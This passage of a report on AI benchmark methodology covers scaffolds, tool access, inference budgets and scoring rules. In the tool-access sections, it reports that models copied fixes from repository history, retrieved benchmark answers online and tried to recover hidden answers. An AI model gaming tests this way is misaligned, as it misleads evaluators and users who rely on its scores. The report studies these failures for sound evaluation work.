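The 95% intervals for the two models overlap in both rows, so this reversal could be partly or wholly chance. A larger reversal depends on how the evaluator counts faulty attempts. Opus 4.7 trails Gemini by 14 points with ReAct. With planner-actor-rater, it leads by 8.5 points if faulty attempts are excluded, but trails by 5 if they count as failures.

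Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held among the three Claude models on Level 1 once the faulty attempts were removed, but not on Level 2. So better models won't necessarily be less dependent on the scaffold.

Some evidence also suggests that rankings hold up better than scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. The two findings are compatible because an interaction of 6 or 7 points rarely changes the order of models that are far apart. It can easily reverse two models that are 3 points apart, as neighbors at the top of a leaderboard usually are.

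### Scaffolds on SWE-bench

SWE-bench has many more scaffolds, but nobody assigned them to models in a controlled way. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 254 public submissions to the benchmark without running any models. The study came out in September 2026, but the submissions date from 2023 to 2025. Of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, only 61 had a single usable label for the model, and some of those labels spelled the same model's name differently.

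Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 78 of the 500 tasks, or 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points.

Only part of this range comes from the scaffold. Some teams submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, and the median range of their scores was 5.4 points. EPAM's agent solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably in part because the team kept improving it. Scaffolds from 2023 also widen the range, so the difference between two good current scaffolds may be much smaller than 15.6 points.

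Liu and colleagues then fitted the scores with a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = \mu + \alpha_{\text{scaffold}} + \beta_{\text{model}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, and each scaffold and each model raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. The fit explained 98.9% of the variation in scores. The estimated effects ranged over 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, so the two ranges were similar.

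The fit doesn't show that scaffold effects simply add to model effects, or that a leaderboard could subtract the scaffold's effect. It covers 20 combinations of ten scaffolds and seven models, and it has 16 adjustable numbers (one baseline, nine for scaffolds and six for models). With that many, even a fit to random scores would explain about 79% of the variation on average. The estimates also don't show how much a scaffold itself changes a score, because teams choose models and scaffolds together, tune them for each other, and put in different amounts of work.

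Nine sets of two models and two scaffolds provided a more direct test of whether the gap between scaffolds depends on the model. In six sets, the gap still differed significantly between models after correcting for the number of tests. EPAM's agent beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In two of the nine sets, the better scaffold changed with the model. One of these compared EPAM's agent with the Agentless scaffold, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

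Both reversals involve EPAM's agent, whose three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by up to 116 tasks. The significance test accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between submissions, so the evidence for these reversals is weaker than the p-values (below 0.001) suggest.

### Why the top SWE-bench entries can't be ordered

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the leaderboard can still rank its best entries. The top two each solved 396 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks affect their order.

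The leading agents didn't specialize much either. In a typical pair, the higher-scoring agent solved 93.5% of the tasks the other solved. If each had solved a random set of tasks, the expected overlap would be about 77%.

None of the 29 pairs of neighboring entries in the top thirty differed significantly under McNemar's test. The median gap between neighbors was one solved task, although the median pair had different results on 61 tasks. Huang had already reached a similar conclusion about the top ten by weighting the repositories equally.

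Removing the tasks that the leading systems all solve or all fail would make the leaderboard look more decisive. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty systems' results differed, the spread of scores among the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Still, none of the 29 adjacent pairs differed significantly, because the significance test already ignored tasks on which both systems got the same result. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be a slow solution, since it would typically take about 26,000 tasks to separate the leading pairs that weren't tied.

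The full SWE-bench test set, by contrast, has 2,294 tasks, and its 24 submissions scored from 0.2% to 52.6%. The same significance test found differences in 14 of the 23 neighboring pairs. So SWE-bench can distinguish agents whose scores are far enough apart, and entries further apart in the Verified top thirty sometimes differ significantly too. Liu and colleagues recommend grouping the Verified entries into tiers, though they don't claim that the agents within a tier are equal. Their method gives three tiers, or two after correcting for the number of comparisons.

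The gaps at the top of a leaderboard are too small to show which complete system is better. They are even less help in choosing a model, because each system combines a model with a scaffold that may have raised or lowered its score by several points.

### The interface and the hosting company

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. It considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a test. Epoch suggests using a standardized scaffold to compare models, because evaluators who customize one for each model may keep adjusting it until the score rises. It recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that current AI can do.

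Scores can also change when the scaffold stays the same, because a scaffold sends its requests through a programming interface, or API, and one model may be available through several. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions format. Many companies support the older format, so it is convenient for testing many models with the same code. But MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the common format. Both companies were reporting on their own products. A gap of 23 points would be enough to reorder most leaderboards, and readers couldn't detect it from a table that lists only model names.

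Anyone testing an open-weight model must also choose a host, because many companies can host the same model. Epoch tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found differences between hosts for every model. Apart from the faulty responses described earlier, some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions, so Epoch had to exclude hosts that didn't allow that many.

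In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which lowered the scores of unreliable hosts. Epoch normally resolves such errors before publishing benchmark scores. An evaluator who doesn't could rank a model lower because its host was busy. The developer's own service can provide a reference score, but Epoch warns that this service often has weaker data security than other hosts, so evaluators may not want to send it private test questions.

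## How tool access changes what is tested

Most parts of a scaffold help a model do a task, but a tool can do some of the task itself, which changes the skill being tested. It helps to separate three questions: what a model can do alone, what it can do with a given tool, and how well it chooses and uses tools.

### A calculator and a search engine

To answer "What is 4,738 × 6,291?", a model without tools has to work through the partial products in text, and one slip makes the answer wrong. A model with a calculator only has to enter the two numbers and copy out 29,806,758. The question then tests little more than whether the model uses the calculator.

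If a word problem ends in a multiplication, a model with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to multiply. A tester who wants to measure reasoning might prefer to provide the calculator, because it removes failures caused by arithmetic mistakes.

A code interpreter can replace some of the reasoning too. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 7 but not by both. A student needs a counting argument to get the answer, 381, while a program can check all 999 numbers.

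Without tools, a model asked "What error rate won the ImageNet contest in 2010?" has to remember the figure of 28.2%, or recognize that it doesn't know. With web search, it has to write a query, pick a reliable page and avoid copying the figure for another year. A model with a poor memory could do well with search, so a high score on a test that allows it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

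Answering the third question, how well a model uses tools, requires tasks that are impossible without them. One benchmark of this kind in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, which has 1,117 tasks in simulated business software. The model makes a series of calls to the software, and the grader checks whether the records end up in the right state.

### The same models with and without tools

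Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Developers report some HLE scores with tools and some without, and often report only one of the two for a given model.

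The HLE figures below come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results, and from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which cites DeepSeek. The AIME 2025 figures, for the mathematics exam, come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

| Benchmark | Model | No tools | With tools | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| HLE | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
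| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 100% | 13.0 |

On HLE, tools cut Mythos Preview's lead over DeepSeek's model from 14.1 points to 4.7, partly because DeepSeek's model had more room to improve. Its net gain also equals a larger share of the questions it had missed without tools, at 30% compared with 18% for Mythos Preview.

Some of the difference may come from the tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, code execution and up to 3 million tokens per question, with compaction. DeepSeek's model card doesn't detail the tools its model had. Each company also tested its own model, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

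On AIME, the only tool was code execution. The two models were 8 points apart without it, and both scored 100% with it. The exam keeps its arithmetic simple, but a program can still check thousands of cases where a student would need an argument. The tie doesn't show that the models are equally good at mathematics with code, because a harder exam might separate them.

Comparing a score achieved with tools to one achieved without them can make the gap between two models look much larger than it is. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) without tools in November 2025. DeepSeek's model scored 60.0% with tools, 22.5 points higher, but it led by only 5.2 points when neither model used tools. Zoom started a separate HLE leaderboard for agents with tools partly because the official one leaves tools out.

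A score with tools also doesn't show why one model trails another. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 57.2% for Astra on HLE with tools, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.8% for Claude Fable 5. It gives no scores without tools. Astra may have scored lower because it knows less, searches less well, or had worse tools.

Poor searching seems the least likely of these. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web, Astra scored 91.5% and Fable 5 scored 87.4%. Astra therefore led Fable 5 by 4.1 points on one test with web access and trailed it by 6.6 on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists HLE under "Agentic search", but the questions depend on a lot besides search.

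### When the answer is within reach

Tools can also let a model find the answer to a test item instead of working it out. This contamination happens during the test, so it can affect items that never appeared in the training data. Epoch AI warns that a model with web access may find the original dataset or a site that has reposted part of a problem. Evaluators can block known sites but must keep updating the list as new copies appear.

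For Mythos Preview's HLE run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and it regraded confirmed cases of retrieved answers as incorrect. Another developer might block fewer sites, which would tend to raise its model's score.

The possible size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a model finds the answers to a fraction $f$ of the items, and would have solved a fraction $p$ of those items anyway. Finding the answers then adds

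$$\text{gain} = f(1-p)$$

to its score. If it finds answers to 5% of the items and would have solved half of them, it gains 2.5 points. That is about half of Mythos Preview's 4.7-point lead on HLE with tools.

Some of the best measurements of how tool access changes a test come from coding benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from the history of existing projects, and in some test setups the model could still see that history, including the fix it was supposed to write. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed a sample of runs and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the answer from the repository in more than 12% of their runs in the sample, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

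By the formula above, a rate of 12% adds at most 12 points to a score, or 6 if the model would have solved half of those tasks itself. Datacurve has an interest in finding faults with a rival benchmark, but CAIS found the same problem independently. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking access to both the project history and the websites that host the fixes.

With those routes closed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%. This suggests that copied answers didn't account for much of the scores Anthropic published. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the scaffolds may have differed and CAIS didn't publish a matching run with the routes open.

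Artificial Analysis removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the removal but gives no reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed it because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history.

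Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, and the ranking changed. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

That change can't all be attributed to copying. DeepSWE has different tasks, and an agent that doesn't copy fixes is also more likely to fail SWE-Bench Pro's many broken tasks.

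*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover hidden answers it could not access, mostly on the hardest problems.

### Which searches should count

Cutting off the internet prevents most cases of agents looking up the answer, but it also prevents ordinary work like reading documentation. For the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis instead checks whether the agent found the answer online or only information that helped it reach one. Agents may consult a library's documentation before writing their own code, but an agent that downloads the reference solution scores zero, even if it then rewrites it. An agent that looks for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task still passes.

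An AI judge reads the full record of each passing attempt and decides whether the agent found an existing answer, so some verdicts will be wrong. Scoring such an attempt as zero also penalizes the agent rather than estimating what it could have done, because it might have solved the task without the answer. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but found the answers to 12 of them, its adjusted score is 48%. Its score with no answers available would probably be between 48% and 60%.

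Google DeepMind now reports "cheating adjusted accuracy" on Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Neon and 61.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its table omits the unadjusted scores, so readers can't see how much the adjustment lowered each model's score. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is less than half a task.

Private tests make answers harder to find. Artificial Analysis bases 60% of its current Intelligence Index on tests with private items or withheld answers. But the answer to a private item may still be available online. The tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 are private but come from open-source projects, so Artificial Analysis checks whether agents with internet access looked up the original change.

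### People and models with different tools

Comparisons between models and people have a similar problem, because they often have different tools. Students take AIME without calculators, so it is fairer to compare their scores with Gemini 3 Pro's 95.0% without tools than with its 100% with code.

ARC Prize encountered this with its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It tested GPT-6 Astra with the two scaffolds on its leaderboard and with a third, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. Astra wrote new programs for each game, including some that read the board, simulated the rules and searched for a route to the goal. In a maze game with guards, it started with a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. Another program checked the predictions against what happened in the game.

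The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This matters a lot for ARC-AGI-3 because the score counts actions in the game but not thinking. Once a program simulates the rules correctly, it can try thousands of moves without using any actions. A person has to imagine those moves or use real actions to try them. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, not as a comparison with people.

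The claim that Astra matches people in efficiency comes from a different run, with the provider adapter. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Astra could keep written notes and its earlier reasoning, while people had to rely on memory. The roughly 500 testers were also members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for puzzle skill. The result is good evidence that Astra beats a typical person under those conditions, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with a programmer who has a laptop.

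A fuller comparison would test people and models both with and without code. If code helped both about equally, whether the test allowed it would matter little. If it helped models much more, anyone claiming that models outperform people would have to specify which tools were allowed.

### Whether tool use should count as capability

The case for testing with tools is that people rarely work without them. A scientist who looks up a constant and runs a simulation is still doing science, and a company that buys a model will usually connect it to search and software. Using tools also takes skill, because a model has to judge when to search, which source to trust and whether a program's output makes sense. Artificial Analysis now gives models a code interpreter on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, which seems reasonable because researchers in the field use computers every day.

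The objection to allowing tools is that they can hide differences between models. A reader who saw only the AIME scores with code would not know that Sonnet 4.5 had missed 13% of the problems without it. That weakness could matter in work where a program can't do the step the model gets wrong. A score with tools also reflects the quality of the search engine, and possibly answers that other people posted online.

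Tools don't always bring models' scores closer together. On the coding benchmark SWE-sweep, Google DeepMind reports 12.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 11.6% for GPT-6.2 Sol with the same minimal scaffold. With each provider's own scaffold, Gemini 4 Neon scored 39.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 8.3%. These scaffolds differ in more than their tools, so the wider gap may have other causes. The results do show that a small gap in a minimal setup can widen in a richer one.

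Both arguments are right about different claims:

| Test condition | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| No tools | What the model knows and can work out by itself |
| The same tools for every model | Which model does better with those tools |
| Each developer's own tools | Which complete system does better |
| Tasks that require tools | How well the model chooses and operates them |

A score does not support any of these claims if we don't know which tools the model had. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about tools or setup.

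When scores with and without tools are both available, the more useful one depends on how people will use the model. A company choosing between Mythos Preview and DeepSeek's model for a network without internet access should give more weight to the 14.1-point gap on HLE without tools. If its staff will use the model with web search, the 4.7-point gap with tools is more relevant, as long as their tools are similar to the ones in the tests.

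## How inference budgets change the order of models

A model with a good scaffold and the right tools can still fail a task because it runs out of inference budget. Its score is one point on a curve of performance against budget. If two models' curves cross, their order depends on the limit the evaluator set.

### What a budget can limit

Evaluators limit at least five things:

- *Tokens per answer.* The output stops after a fixed number of tokens. If the final answer hasn't appeared by then, the item usually scores zero.
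- *Steps.* An agent gets a fixed number of turns. Evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro commonly allow up to 250.
- *Attempts.* The model can submit more than one answer, or the evaluator runs the whole task several times.
- *Elapsed time.* On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% at about 75 minutes.
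- *Money.* The evaluator caps or reports the bill for each task.

These limits don't convert neatly into one another. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so it reads far more tokens than it writes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million during the Intelligence Index tests, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A limit of a million tokens per task could be generous if it covered only output but tight if it also covered input.

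Changing a model's reasoning-effort setting moves it along its curve of score against cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task on low effort and $3.26 on max. More effort usually raises the score, but on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, Astra scored higher on "none" than on "low".

### Several tries at the same task

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

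$$P(\text{at least one success in } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

$$P(\text{success on all } k) = p^k$$

Papers often use pass@k for the chance that a model solves a task in at least one of k tries, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds in all k. More tries raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so the two measures can rank the same two models differently.

Take a model A that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, and a model B that has a 30% chance on every task:

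| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 60% | 30% |
| At least one success in three | 60% | 65.7% |
| Three successes in three | 60% | 2.7% |

Extra tries don't change A's score, because A either always solves a task or never does. B's chance of at least one success in three tries is $1 - 0.7^3 = 65.7\%$, and its chance of succeeding on all three is $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. B leads when one success in three tries is enough, and A leads on the other two measures.

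The formulas apply to each task separately, and putting an average score into them can give badly wrong answers. With A's average of 60%, they give at least one success in three tries on 93.6% of tasks and three successes on 21.6%, but the true figure is 60% in both cases. Readers therefore can't tell how a model would do with more tries from a leaderboard that publishes only the average.

For research with a reliable checker, such as a search for faster algorithms, the better measure is whether at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. B would eventually solve every task, after 3.3 tries on average, while A would never solve 40% of them. Without a checker, B loses this advantage because picking one of its three answers at random gives a success rate of only 30%.

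Success on all $k$ attempts is the better measure for unattended work, such as issuing refunds overnight, because nobody is there to discard the bad attempts. A is also easier to manage, because staff can learn which cases it can't handle and do those themselves.

### Where larger budgets kept raising scores

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far scores rise when models get much larger inference budgets than usual. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, using one simple scaffold with compaction.

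Each model ran every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each submission, the model received feedback on whether the answer was correct in five of the runs, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other five. A run ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual one, or above the top of the usual range. HealthBench Hard scores answers to medical questions against criteria that doctors wrote.

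| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

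Terminal-Bench looks flat here mainly because its budget grew by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, close to the 11.7 that FrontierMath gained from one. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit. The same calculation gives about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench, where every model had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

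McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two cybersecurity tests. On a set of 71 puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Newer models usually benefited more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off earlier than the others, so a small budget would hide part of the newer models' lead. This evidence is limited, because 11.7 points on 12 problems is only 1.4 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models.

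The curves can't fall, because a task counts as solved once any submission is correct, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring is reasonable if a checker will pick out the correct answer, but it overstates what a user without a checker would get. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

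Telling the model whether its answer was right mattered most on HLE, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Models typically made many short attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying plausible answers until one was right. A scientist with an open question usually has nobody to confirm a guess. McFadyen and colleagues agree that such feedback is most realistic for work like programming or formal proofs, where a checker already exists.

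An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or ten short ones. On HLE, the models solved an average of 41.7% of tasks with one long run and 60.6% in at least one of ten short runs. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs. Two evaluators could therefore give every model the same total budget and still favor different models.

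The study used only one scaffold, so a curve that levels off may show the limits of that scaffold rather than of the model. The study also didn't test whether a larger budget changes which model comes first.

### When the leader changes with the token limit

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) on 2,017 questions from three benchmarks. They ran the questions under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer, and counted an answer as wrong if the limit cut it off.

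The leaders at four of the limits were as follows. An asterisk marks a lead over second place that was significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 70B, 62.4%* | gpt-oss, 79.2% | gpt-oss, 92.3%* | gpt-oss, 94.9%* |
| MATH-500 | Llama 70B, 21.3%* | Llama 70B, 49.4%* | Llama 70B, 63.3%* | gpt-oss, 70.8% |
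| GPQA Diamond | Llama 8B, 7.1% | Llama 8B, 21.2%* | Llama 70B, 40.9%* | gpt-oss, 51.0% |

The paper reports significant reversals on all three benchmarks, but only the one on GSM8K is well supported. There, Llama 70B led gpt-oss by 14 points at 256 tokens, and gpt-oss led every other model by at least 12 points at 1,024 tokens. On MATH-500, the leader changed only at 4,096 tokens, where gpt-oss was ahead by 3.7 points, which isn't a significant lead ($p = 0.11$).

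On GPQA Diamond, the final lead is one point. The smallest model's lead at 512 tokens is significant on its own ($p \approx 0.03$), but the table contains 12 comparisons. The model's score of 21.2% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model came first mostly because it finished more of its answers.

Cut-off answers probably explain most of the other changes too. The prompts didn't mention the limit, so a model couldn't shorten its work to fit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also turned off random sampling, which means a model should write the same text under every limit and stop at a different place. The curves then show how soon each model finishes a correct answer, and models that write less have an advantage at small limits. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of its GPQA answers, compared with 0.5% for Llama 70B.

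To account for unfinished answers, Guedes de Souza and Panisson compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, the largest limit, gpt-oss still led on GSM8K, with 95.9% to Qwen's 93.2%, and on GPQA, with 85.9% to 64.8%, though only 71 GPQA questions remained. On MATH-500, Qwen led with 86.7%, so gpt-oss had come first on the full set because it finished more often. These results don't show that any model reasons better than its rivals at 256 tokens.

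The paper also describes 1,193 cases of "overthinking", in which a model finished its answer under two limits but was right only under the smaller one. But a limit that isn't part of the model's input shouldn't affect an answer that ends before reaching it. Variation between runs or between hosting companies seems a more likely cause. Llama 8B, which ran on three hosts, had the most cases.

The results are still useful to anyone who must cap answer length, for example to keep a phone app fast. They are less informative about leading models, which use far more tokens. GPT-6 Astra generated about 27,000 tokens per task on the September version of the Intelligence Index.

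### Trials and reasoning settings on SWE-bench Verified

Developers often change the budget between releases, so even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified with reasoning off, and it seems to have done the same for Opus 4.5, whose score is an average of five trials. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it went back to five trials and used maximum reasoning effort.

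The number of trials is the less serious of these changes because averaging more trials doesn't raise the expected score. It only reduces run-to-run error, which is less than half as large with 25 trials as with five. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3 and OpenAI averaged four for o3-mini, but that difference alone wouldn't favor either company. Turning on reasoning gives the model more tokens to work with, which can raise its score. Opus 4.6 was newer than Opus 4.5 and also had a larger budget, so readers can't tell from the two published scores how much each contributed to any rise.

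Averaging several trials makes a score more precise, but scoring only the most common answer can raise the expected score. On AIME, OpenAI reported results for o1 using the most common of 64 answers, and for o3 it used 8. Suppose that on each question a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among six wrong answers. A single try would score 40% on average, but the most common of 64 answers would almost always be right. "64 trials" could therefore describe a more precise estimate of 40% or a score close to 100%.

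### What to hold equal

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal token budgets, which is simple and doesn't depend on prices. But tokens from different models don't represent the same amount of text, computation or money. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model used roughly 10–30% more output tokens but cost 31% less per task at max effort. The new model therefore looks less efficient on a token budget but more efficient on a dollar budget.

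Equal cost is closer to what a buyer wants to know. Artificial Analysis now calculates the cost per task of its index as

$$\text{cost per task} = \sum_j w_j \frac{C_j}{n_j}$$

where $C_j$ is the model's total bill for test $j$, $n_j$ is the number of tasks in it and $w_j$ is the test's weight in the index. This can give a very different picture from the price list. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a task cost only about 60% more, because Astra used fewer of them.

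Rankings at equal cost depend partly on business decisions about pricing, so a price cut can change which model leads even if no model has changed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it charged 20% less per token than for GPT-6 Astra and cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens.

The figure also depends on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in September, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, the Korean version of its page on the model, gives $6.24 on the current index. The token prices were the same, but Artificial Analysis replaced or revised several of the index's tests in October.

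An evaluator who publishes the full curve of score against inference budget doesn't have to choose one budget, and readers can look up the scores at their own. The main objection is the expense of testing every model at several budgets, some of them very costly. There is also no overall winner when the curves cross, but that seems acceptable because the order of the models then depends on the budget.

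A last option is to compare the best score each model can reach at any budget. This makes sense for safety tests, where the worry is what a well-funded attacker could do. But it is hard to know when to stop raising the budget, as the cybersecurity puzzles showed, and most users couldn't afford to reproduce the result.

In November 2026, one model led on score and another led at a given cost. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Intelligence Index score, 65 points at max effort. It cost $26.54 per task, more than any of the other 72 models in its comparison group, and took 44 minutes, compared with a median of 13. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) describes it as less effective at medium and low effort.

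Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points, the same score as GPT-6 Astra. Sol cost a little under $1 per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. OpenAI made most of the models that no cheaper model matched on score, and Anthropic and Meta made the rest.

Fable 5.2's 8-point lead over GPT-6.2 Sol therefore came at nearly 30 times the cost per task. Spending the same money on repeated attempts with Sol would help if Sol fails at random, like model B, and a checker can recognize a success, but not if Sol fails the same tasks every time, like model A.

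## How refusals, guesses and missing answers are counted

Benchmarks usually give a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, to refusals, admissions of ignorance, answers cut off by a token limit and requests that the server never completed. Evaluators can count these cases in several reasonable ways, and their choice can determine which model ranks first.

### What a zero can mean

A test item can end in at least five ways: the model answers correctly, answers wrongly, refuses on safety grounds, or abstains because it is uncertain, or its answer is lost to a timeout, a server error or a test limit. Wrong answers are evidence about ability, refusals mostly about what the model tends to do, and abstentions about how well it can identify questions it can't answer, while a lost answer may have nothing to do with the model.

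An evaluator who sees only an unfinished task could mistake a stop by a safety check for a technical fault. OpenAI warns in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action, but in the API, OpenAI stops the task.

A model that runs into a test's limits can also appear less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's internal tests asks models to exploit 20 recent vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which OpenAI attributes to the test's limit of 300 turns. It scored 11.5% at similar settings where it ran into fewer limits.

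Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results affected by persistent API failures, but on some tests it scores errors as zero. The score for GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, is always calculated over 500 attempts, including missing ones. A fixed total prevents a model from scoring higher by failing to respond to hard items, but it can penalize the model for failures it didn't cause.

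### One set of answers under three rules

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and 8 wrong, and refuses 12. Model B answers everything and gets 84 right and 16 wrong.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 80% | 84% | How many requests end in a right answer? |
| Exclude refusals | 90.9% | 84% | When the model answers, how often is it right? |
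| Subtract wrong answers | 72 | 68 | What is the work worth if an error costs as much as a right answer gains? |

B leads under the first rule, and A leads under the other two.

The second rule gives A a score of 80 out of 88. A model can do well under this rule by answering only easy questions, and a model that answers only one question scores 100% if it is right. The rule also scores A and B on different sets of questions. It would be fairer to compare them on only the 88 questions that A answered. B may have got anywhere from 72 to 84 of those right (81.8% to 95.5%), so either model could score higher.

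The third rule depends on the size of the penalty. If each wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the scores are

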